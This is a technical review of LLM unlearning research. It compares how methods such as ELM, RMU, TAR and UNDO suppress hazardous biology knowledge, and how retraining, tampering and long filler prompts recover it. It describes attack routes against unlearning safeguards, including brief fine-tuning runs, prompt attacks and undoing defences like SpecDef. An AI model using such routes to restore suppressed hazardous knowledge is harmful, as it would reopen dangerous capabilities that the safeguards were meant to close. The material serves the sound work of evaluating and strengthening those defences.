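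Gandikota and colleagues' probe result is correct for the questions they used, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the weights. Trying more layers or a more powerful classifier on the same questions wouldn't help if the activations for those questions don't contain the answer. A better test would run the probes on questions in many contexts and report the highest accuracy.

The filler didn't help probes on the RMU model, and it hardly improved RMU's answers. Jang and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU removes knowledge more robustly. However, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that an RMU-trained Zephyr-7B, which started near chance, gained about 28 percentage points after retraining. This suggests that RMU's knowledge can also be recovered by retraining, although RMU resists this kind of prompt better than ELM does.

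### Recovery within a few dozen training steps

Someone who has a model's weights can change them, so for openly released models it matters how much training it takes to undo the erasure. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The researchers trained their own ELM model on 1,600 biology texts, using an adapter of rank 64 instead of 4. Rohit Gandikota, the first author of the ELM paper, is a co-author, which makes a careless implementation less likely.

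Before trying to recover anything, they gave each method an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{(\text{drop in WMDP accuracy}) - (\text{drop in general ability})}{\text{original WMDP accuracy} - 0.25}$$

General ability is a weighted average of scores on MMLU, MT-Bench and AGIEval (questions from human exams). ELM lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.46 and general ability by about 0.03, so its score is (0.46 − 0.03)/0.45, or about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Only representation rerouting (RR), which pushes activations on forget texts away from their original directions, scored higher, at 0.96.

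Che and colleagues then tried five attacks that change only the prompt and six kinds of tampering, which change the weights or activations. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy after the most effective attack of each type.

| Method | Before attacks | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
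| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |

ELM had the second-highest unlearning score, but tampering fully restored its accuracy. Prompt attacks also raised its accuracy more than that of any of the other seven methods. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model against simulated retraining, was the most resistant, but it badly damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation. The TAR model scored 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.8 for the original.

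Che and colleagues' prompt result differs from Gandikota and colleagues' failed searches, probably in part because the two groups had different goals. Gandikota and colleagues tried to make the model begin an answer with a particular sentence. Che and colleagues looked for a single prompt that would improve accuracy across many questions, which tests knowledge more directly.

Fine-tuning was generally the most effective form of tampering. Che and colleagues say their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps and 128 texts, but their list of settings includes runs of 50 steps on 400 texts. The best result for ELM may come from one of the longer runs, so it is safer to say that recovery took at most 50 steps, which is still very few. In the shortest run, a single step on 64 texts about non-hazardous biology raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on so few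 texts could hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions, so it must mostly have restored access to what the models already knew.

Retraining can also raise accuracy on the erased subject by repairing general damage to the model. In *TRIAGE*, a Zephyr-7B model unlearned by gradient ascent regained about 17 points on the erased subject, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%. The researchers conclude that retraining had partly repaired a broken model rather than restored the erased knowledge. Such repair can't explain much of the ELM result, because Che and colleagues' ELM model still scored 59% on MMLU, compared with 64% for the original, and lost almost nothing on MT-Bench.

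### Why the retraining tests disagree

Gandikota and colleagues recovered about a third of the lost biology accuracy, while Che and colleagues recovered all of it. Taking the best of several attacks biases the higher figure upward, but chance can explain only a little of the gap. The two retrained models' scores differ by 29 points, and the standard error of a score near 70% is about 1.3 points on a test of about 1,270 questions.

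The two studies used different base models and adapters, so part of the disagreement may come from the ELM models themselves. But the more likely cause is that Gandikota and colleagues report one retraining run, whereas Che and colleagues tried many combinations of texts, numbers of steps and learning rates.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the learning rate matters by retraining unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at five learning rates and recording the number of steps and the final biology accuracy. The table gives the slowest and fastest rates.

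| Method | Accuracy before retraining | Slowest rate: steps and final accuracy | Fastest rate: steps and final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 steps, 60.7% | 20 steps, 67.1% |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 steps, 55.8% | 23 steps, 65.1% |
| RR | 25.1% | 300 steps, 59.5% | 23 steps, 64.3% |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 steps, 46.8% | 33 steps, 65.0% |
| NPO | 28.2% | 510 steps, 50.6% | 46 steps, 63.1% |
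| TAR | 29.0% | 510 steps, 30.7% | 66 steps, 61.8% |

At the lowest learning rate, several methods still looked resistant after 510 steps, but at the highest they all passed 60% within 66 steps. ELM needed the fewest steps at both rates. If Gandikota and colleagues used a low learning rate or stopped early, that could explain why they recovered only part of the knowledge. But the knowledge returned quickly in ELM here even at the lowest rate, which suggests that the learning rate may not be the whole reason.

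These figures alone don't show whether the models had kept the knowledge or learned it during training, because a model that had never known the material might also have improved with training. Che and colleagues' single-step run gives clearer evidence because it left so little room for new learning.

Rosati and colleagues also give a reason not to treat slow recovery as proof that knowledge was removed. Their method, SpecDef, which they applied to an ELM model, enlarges some of a model's weights and adds layers that cancel the effect on its output. The model should give the same answers as before, but ordinary training becomes unstable unless the steps are so small that they achieve almost nothing. SpecDef therefore makes retraining harder without removing any knowledge. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows enough about such a defence can undo it, though this makes the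 model somewhat larger. Even if ELM had made retraining harder, as Gandikota and colleagues believed, that wouldn't have shown that the biology knowledge was gone.

### Facts that return without being in the new texts

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* describes a test that retrains models on texts that don't contain the answers. The test covers 11 subjects, including Harry Potter, golf, baseball and ancient Rome. The researchers used 50 open questions about each subject to compare ELM and other methods with their own, PISCES, which looks for directions in the weights that represent a concept and edits them.

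For the retraining, they collected articles and generated texts about each subject, then removed sentences that might answer a test question. One filter compared the meaning of each sentence with the answers, and another used a question-answering model to look for answers in the sentences. They checked 5% of the remaining paragraphs by hand and found no answers. The results are percentages of the original model's accuracy, so 100% means full recovery.

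| Model | Method | After erasure | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ELM | 15.0% | 85.4% |
| | RMU | 21.8% | 79.4% |
| | PISCES | 14.3% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ELM | 21.2% | 103.1% |
| | RMU | 8.3% | 93.2% |
| | PISCES | 7.7% | 65.4% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the ELM model recovered everything, within a margin of error of about 10 points. The filters may have missed some indirect clues, such as a description from which a model could guess the answer. But the PISCES models were trained on the same texts and recovered much less. If they could learn from those texts as easily as the ELM models could, the extra 34 to 38 points that the ELM models regained would have to come from knowledge left in their weights, not from the clues.

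Before retraining the models, the same researchers tried adversarial prompts on five of the subjects and found almost no effect on ELM, RMU or PISCES. Resistance to those prompts therefore didn't predict resistance to retraining, which further weakens the argument Gandikota and colleagues made from their failed searches.

The published answers also look more like suppression than ignorance. When asked for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father, the original Gemma model replied "Lucius". The ELM model called the question a classic joke and answered with a row of punctuation marks. It also called a simple question about a golf course a riddle. Someone unfamiliar with either subject would have no reason to treat the questions as jokes or riddles.

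ELM could also damage knowledge that the researchers wanted to keep, while leaving most of the targeted knowledge recoverable. On subjects close to the erased one, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when erasing Harry Potter, the ELM version of Gemma 2 2B retained only 54% of its original accuracy, compared with 77% for RMU and 84% for PISCES.

Using only one Wikipedia article per subject as the forget set may again have put ELM at a disadvantage here, though the researchers tried 100 combinations of settings for each subject. The filler results don't have this weakness, because Jang and colleagues tested models that Gandikota and colleagues had trained on thousands of texts.

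## Why copying an ignorant model need not remove knowledge

Knowledge could remain in a model's weights even if the model were trained to match an oracle, which is a model that had the same training as the original except for the texts to be forgotten. For example, researchers could train the original model until its predictions matched those of an oracle that had never seen anything about Harry Potter, on every text in the forget and retain sets, and the original's weights could still contain knowledge of Harry Potter. An oracle would still be a better target than ELM's novice, which only acts ignorant, because models that play ignorant characters often leak what those characters shouldn't know. This flaw in the target might explain the recovery of ELM's biology knowledge.

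### Many weights with the same outputs

The loss compares only predictions, and only on the training texts $D$. It reaches its minimum for any weights θ that satisfy

$$P_\theta(v \mid x) = P_{oracle}(v \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

The oracle's own weights would reproduce its predictions, but so would a model that contains the whole original model and a switch that replaces the original predictions with the oracle's on texts about Harry Potter. On other texts the original and the oracle already agree closely, so the switch can stay off. This model and the oracle would therefore have nearly the same training loss.

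The survey *SoK* (2025) similarly describes gradient ascent as treating the forget texts as a signal that triggers the unlearned behaviour. Gradient ascent has no oracle to copy, but training with a better target could still produce the same trigger.

The switch also only has to work on inputs like those in training. Jang and colleagues found that putting unrelated text in front of a question brought back many of ELM's answers. A larger forget set would cover more inputs, but someone has to choose the texts. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies requests to stop a model from reproducing a song or book. The person making such a request rarely knows which documents and quotations in the training data taught the model the text. Choosing texts by shared words or exact matches often suppressed the song or book only weakly. Facts about a novel are probably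 harder to cover than its exact wording, because people can ask about them in many ways.

Matching outputs also leaves the computation behind them open. A model could work out "Hermione" in its middle layers and cancel the name before the last one. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) treats this as a problem in information theory. It divides a model into a backbone, which computes the hidden activations $H$, and a decoder, which turns them into the output $Y$. If $S$ is the secret, a standard inequality gives

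$$I(S; Y) \le I(S; H)$$

The output can't contain more information about the secret than the activations do, but it can contain much less. If the decoder ignores $S$, the output contains almost no information about the secret, but the amount in the activations doesn't change because it depends only on the backbone.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in trained models. In the first two-thirds of the layers, activations for the same input pointed in almost the same direction before and after unlearning, and diverged sharply only in later layers. ELM edits early layers, so its models may instead fail to retrieve the knowledge. Either kind of model could produce output that matches the oracle's.

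### Why training tends to leave the knowledge in place

Training won't necessarily find a switch solution just because one exists. But it starts from weights that contain the knowledge and stops changing them once the outputs match, so it tends to find a solution close to those starting weights.

A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose it adds $k \times g$ to the logit of "Hermione", where $k$ stores the fact and $g$ controls how much the fact affects the output. The original model has $k = 4$ and $g = 1$, while the oracle adds nothing. The model would match the oracle if either weight were zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other, so it changes $g$ faster. With very small steps, $k^2 - g^2$ stays at 15 throughout, so training ends with $g = 0$ and $k = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$. The output then matches the oracle's, but $k$ keeps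 about 97% of its original value.

If somebody then retrains the model to name Hermione, the product grows at a rate proportional to $k^2 + g^2$. That sum is 15 for the trained model but only 1 for a model with $k = 0$ and $g = 1$, which has the switch but never stored the fact. The two models give the same output, yet the trained one begins to relearn 15 times faster. The result depends on the starting numbers, since training from $k = 1$ and $g = 4$ would remove the fact and keep the switch. But in a real network, a fact likely depends on many weights, and blocking its use should usually take a smaller change than erasing the fact from all of them.

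With a low-rank adapter, no assumption about gradient descent is necessary. The adapted layer multiplies its input by

$$W' = W + BA$$

and training changes only $A$ and $B$. However well the outputs match the oracle's, deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly. A developer could merge the adapter into $W$ and release only the sum, and an outsider would then have to find the way back. That some way back exists proves little, because adding the right numbers can turn any model into any other. What matters is how hard it is to find, and Che and colleagues recovered an ELM model's biology score within 50 training steps.

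### A knowledgeable model trained to match an oracle

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built real oracles to test whether matching a perfect target would be enough to remove knowledge. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. One pair learned languages and the other learned arithmetic.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
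|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Skill to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Skill to forget | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Original model's training | 1 billion tokens of each language | All four operations and English text |
| Oracle's training | The English half | Addition, subtraction and more English text |
| Data for relearning | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |

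They then trained the original model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on both the texts to keep and the texts to forget. For comparison, they trained a second student the same way, starting from random weights. The KL divergence between each student and the oracle fell almost to zero.

Finally, they retrained both students and the oracle on the forgotten skill for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and used the best result for the attacker at each point. In both language and arithmetic, the student that started as the original model relearned much faster than the oracle at every learning rate, while the student that started from random weights relearned at close to the oracle's speed. Lee and colleagues plot these speeds as curves and don't give a single ratio.

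This is a much more favourable test than any that ELM has had. The target outputs came from a model that really lacked the knowledge, and the matching covered the same kinds of text as the original training, so neither a novice that leaks knowledge nor a narrow forget set can explain the fast relearning. The two students had nearly the same outputs and differed mainly in their starting weights.

But the original model had also trained on two billion tokens before the matching began, so it had more training overall than the random student. If longer training makes a model quicker to learn any language, part of its advantage may have nothing to do with Korean. Retraining both students on a third language would have shown how much. The models are also tiny, and Korean made up half of the original model's training data. A few facts about one set of novels might be easier to remove than a language.

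### A suppressed model teaching a new one

If a student with random weights doesn't acquire the unwanted knowledge when it copies an oracle, it might not acquire it when it copies a model that only hides the knowledge. This would be more useful, because nobody who has an oracle needs to unlearn anything. In a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill, Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted skill in the original model, then trained a new model of the same size to match the suppressed model's outputs.

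They tried three suppression methods: RMU, GradDiff and MaxEnt. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. MaxEnt pushes predictions on the forget set toward equal probability for every token.

MaxEnt raised the cross-entropy loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about what a model would get by giving each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. GradDiff raised the Korean loss to 35.13, so the model gave the correct tokens far lower probabilities than uniform guessing would. Neither model behaves like a person who doesn't know Korean, but a teacher model only has to avoid passing the skill on to its student.

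In all six combinations of method and skill, the new model relearned more slowly than the suppressed model that had taught it. Some of the relearning curves came close to the curve for data filtering, which produces the oracle by training without the forget data from the start. RMU had the weakest result, in arithmetic. The original model had scored about 87% on both pairs of operations. RMU lowered addition and subtraction to 62% and left multiplication and division at 6.8%, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt. The model suppressed with RMU still got some multiplications right, so the new model could learn them from it.

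The suppression step used labels for less than 0.01% of the training data. Matching the teacher then took as many training steps as training the original model had, though it needed no labels. The method therefore saved nearly all the labelling but little computation. In the discussion of their blog post, also called *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the researchers found the amount of computation surprising and suggested that better distillation settings might reduce it. The original models may also have been trained too little, which would make the number of distillation steps look large by comparison.

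### Damaging the weights first

A cheaper variant starts the student from a damaged copy of the suppressed model instead of from random weights. Lee and colleagues call it UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. Each weight becomes

$$\theta_{damaged} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{suppressed} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a random number of the kind used to initialise a new network, α sets the amount of damage and β the amount of noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a random draw of 0.30 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.218. The student then trains to match the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers 95% of that model's performance on the skill to keep, or has gone through the training data once.

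More damage (a higher α) made relearning slower but took longer to repair. In language, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, and resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the computation used. In arithmetic, the gains were meaningful only from about α = 0.55. Shrinking the weights mattered more than adding noise. At α = 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the original training data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The strongest versions matched data filtering with 60–80% of its computation.

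Other defences lost much of their effect over 500 steps of retraining, while UNDO's results stayed closer to those of data filtering. The study didn't test ELM. The most similar method it tested was UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions but doesn't damage its weights.

A commenter on the blog post had hoped for nearly complete resistance with 1% of the compute needed to train from scratch. Getting halfway to the resistance that data filtering gives took about 30%, which the commenter called "brutally expensive". The researchers replied that no such trade-off had existed before, and that laboratories with better distillation techniques might need less compute.

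Results on WMDP were more modest. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained on two trillion tokens. They had the resources to repair it with only 300 million, or 0.015% as many. At α = 0.25, the model relearned hazardous subjects more slowly, but its MMLU accuracy recovered to only 49%, compared with 55% originally. At α = 0.6, the setting that had worked in language and arithmetic, accuracy stayed at 25%, which is chance. Considering both resistance and general ability, UNDO did about as well as other methods, without the clear lead it had on the small models. The researchers blame the short repair, which is plausible because the small models' repairs used a far larger share of the original training data. However, they haven't shown that a longer repair would work on a model of this size.

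### Why one student keeps the knowledge and the other doesn't

Training a student to copy outputs teaches it whatever it needs to produce them, but does not train it to remove anything else. The original model already has the weights for Korean, and it can match the oracle by simply not using them. A randomly initialized student has no such weights and can match the teacher's predictions without developing them. In the toy model, this student starts with $k$ near zero and never needs to raise it.

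Copying an ignorant model removes knowledge only if that model's predictions don't reveal it. In an experiment with short children's stories, the researchers suppressed a small model's ability to write stories involving trees, then used it as the teacher for a new model. Retraining easily restored the ability, which the researchers attribute to information that remained in the teacher's predictions. They also tried leaving the teacher unsuppressed and removing the texts to be forgotten from the distillation data. This worked for Korean but failed for the stories, where the texts to forget and to keep had similar contexts.

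The blog post gives an example of such a leak. A company has data centres in two towns, and one location is secret. The student never reads a sentence about the secret town. But when a harmless sentence reaches "The company's data centre is in", a teacher that knows both towns gives both a high probability, and the student learns the secret from this prediction. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found the same effect under controlled conditions. Students learned facts that the teacher had memorised but that were missing from their own training data. The study covers only memorised data, so it doesn't show how much broader knowledge would leak.

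This makes the quality of the imitation matter again for a self-conditioned target. A new student would learn the name "Hermione" if it copied a simulated novice that assigns the name a probability of 0.40. ELM's target could reveal less, since it assigns the name only 0.05 at an erasure strength of 2. But the target would also need to keep the name's probability low in texts outside the forget set, such as a list of popular girls' names with a remark about where each comes from.

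In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first author Bruce Lee gives a further reason to start the student from different weights. Research on "subliminal learning" found that a teacher could pass traits to a student through apparently unrelated data only if both started from the same weights. Different starting weights may therefore block hidden traits, but any student can still learn knowledge that shows in the teacher's predictions. An UNDO student still shares part of its teacher's weights, so Lee considers damaging the weights necessary but not sufficient to remove knowledge.

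He also suspects that no method that takes little compute will ever remove a capability from a finished model, because the weights behind it also support many other abilities. He acknowledges that he has no formal argument for why suppressed knowledge must return easily. His experiments also concern broad skills, whereas one of the researchers points out in the discussion of the blog post that models often store individual facts in specific places, which would make those facts better candidates for targeted damage.

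### When to call knowledge removed

The least demanding standard looks only at behaviour. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) defines it with a limit ε on the probability that the model reveals a fact $k$:

$$\Pr\left[y \in \mathcal{Y}(k) \mid x\right] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every query } x$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}(k)$ is the set of replies that would reveal the fact. The model must also keep its other abilities. A refusal trained into the weights, as in DUET by Zhong and colleagues, counts as success here if it holds. ELM falls short even of this standard, because "every query" includes a question preceded by paragraphs of filler. The limit must also be small enough to allow for repeated attempts. With ε = 0.01, someone who samples 100 independent replies has up to a 63% chance of seeing the fact at least once.

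The amount of retraining needed to recover the knowledge is a stricter standard, but it needs a baseline because an ignorant model can learn too. Even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50% on multiplication and division under the attack by Lee and colleagues. *SHRED* (2026) includes such a baseline in its test on TOFU's invented authors. It retrains an unlearned model on 40 of the 400 forgotten questions for 200 steps, then does the same with a model that never saw any of the 400. Suppose the unlearned model improves from 10% to 50% and the other from 10% to 25%. An ignorant model can then gain 15 of the 40 points by learning from those questions, and the other 25 suggest that some knowledge survived.

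This standard depends on the attacks tried, and a defence that makes training unstable can pass without removing anything. The strictest standard therefore requires that the weights contain no usable information about the fact. "Usable" matters because a fact may be so hard for an outsider to extract that its presence makes no practical difference. Unless the training method guarantees that the information is absent, researchers can only approach this standard by trying many ways to recover it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* attributes protection against attackers with full access to the weights only to true forgetting, which it describes as an unsolved problem for large models.

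Users of a hosted model can send it questions but can't see its weights, so behaviour is the most relevant standard. *SoK* argues that suppression may be enough for many commercial uses if the model doesn't reproduce the knowledge under expected conditions. That is too lenient for hazardous knowledge, because attackers will try unexpected conditions. The tests should include reworded questions, long irrelevant contexts and repeated sampling. A host can also monitor requests and replace a model that fails. If it lets customers fine-tune the model, it also needs to test how much fine-tuning is needed to recover the knowledge.

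A developer who releases a model's weights can't monitor their use or take them back, so the model's good behaviour offers little protection. Recovering the knowledge should take nearly as much effort as teaching it to a model trained without the data, even with the strongest of many attacks, and someone may still find a better attack later. The developer also has to keep the original weights private. Zephyr-7B's are public, so anyone who wants the biology knowledge that ELM suppressed can download the original model.
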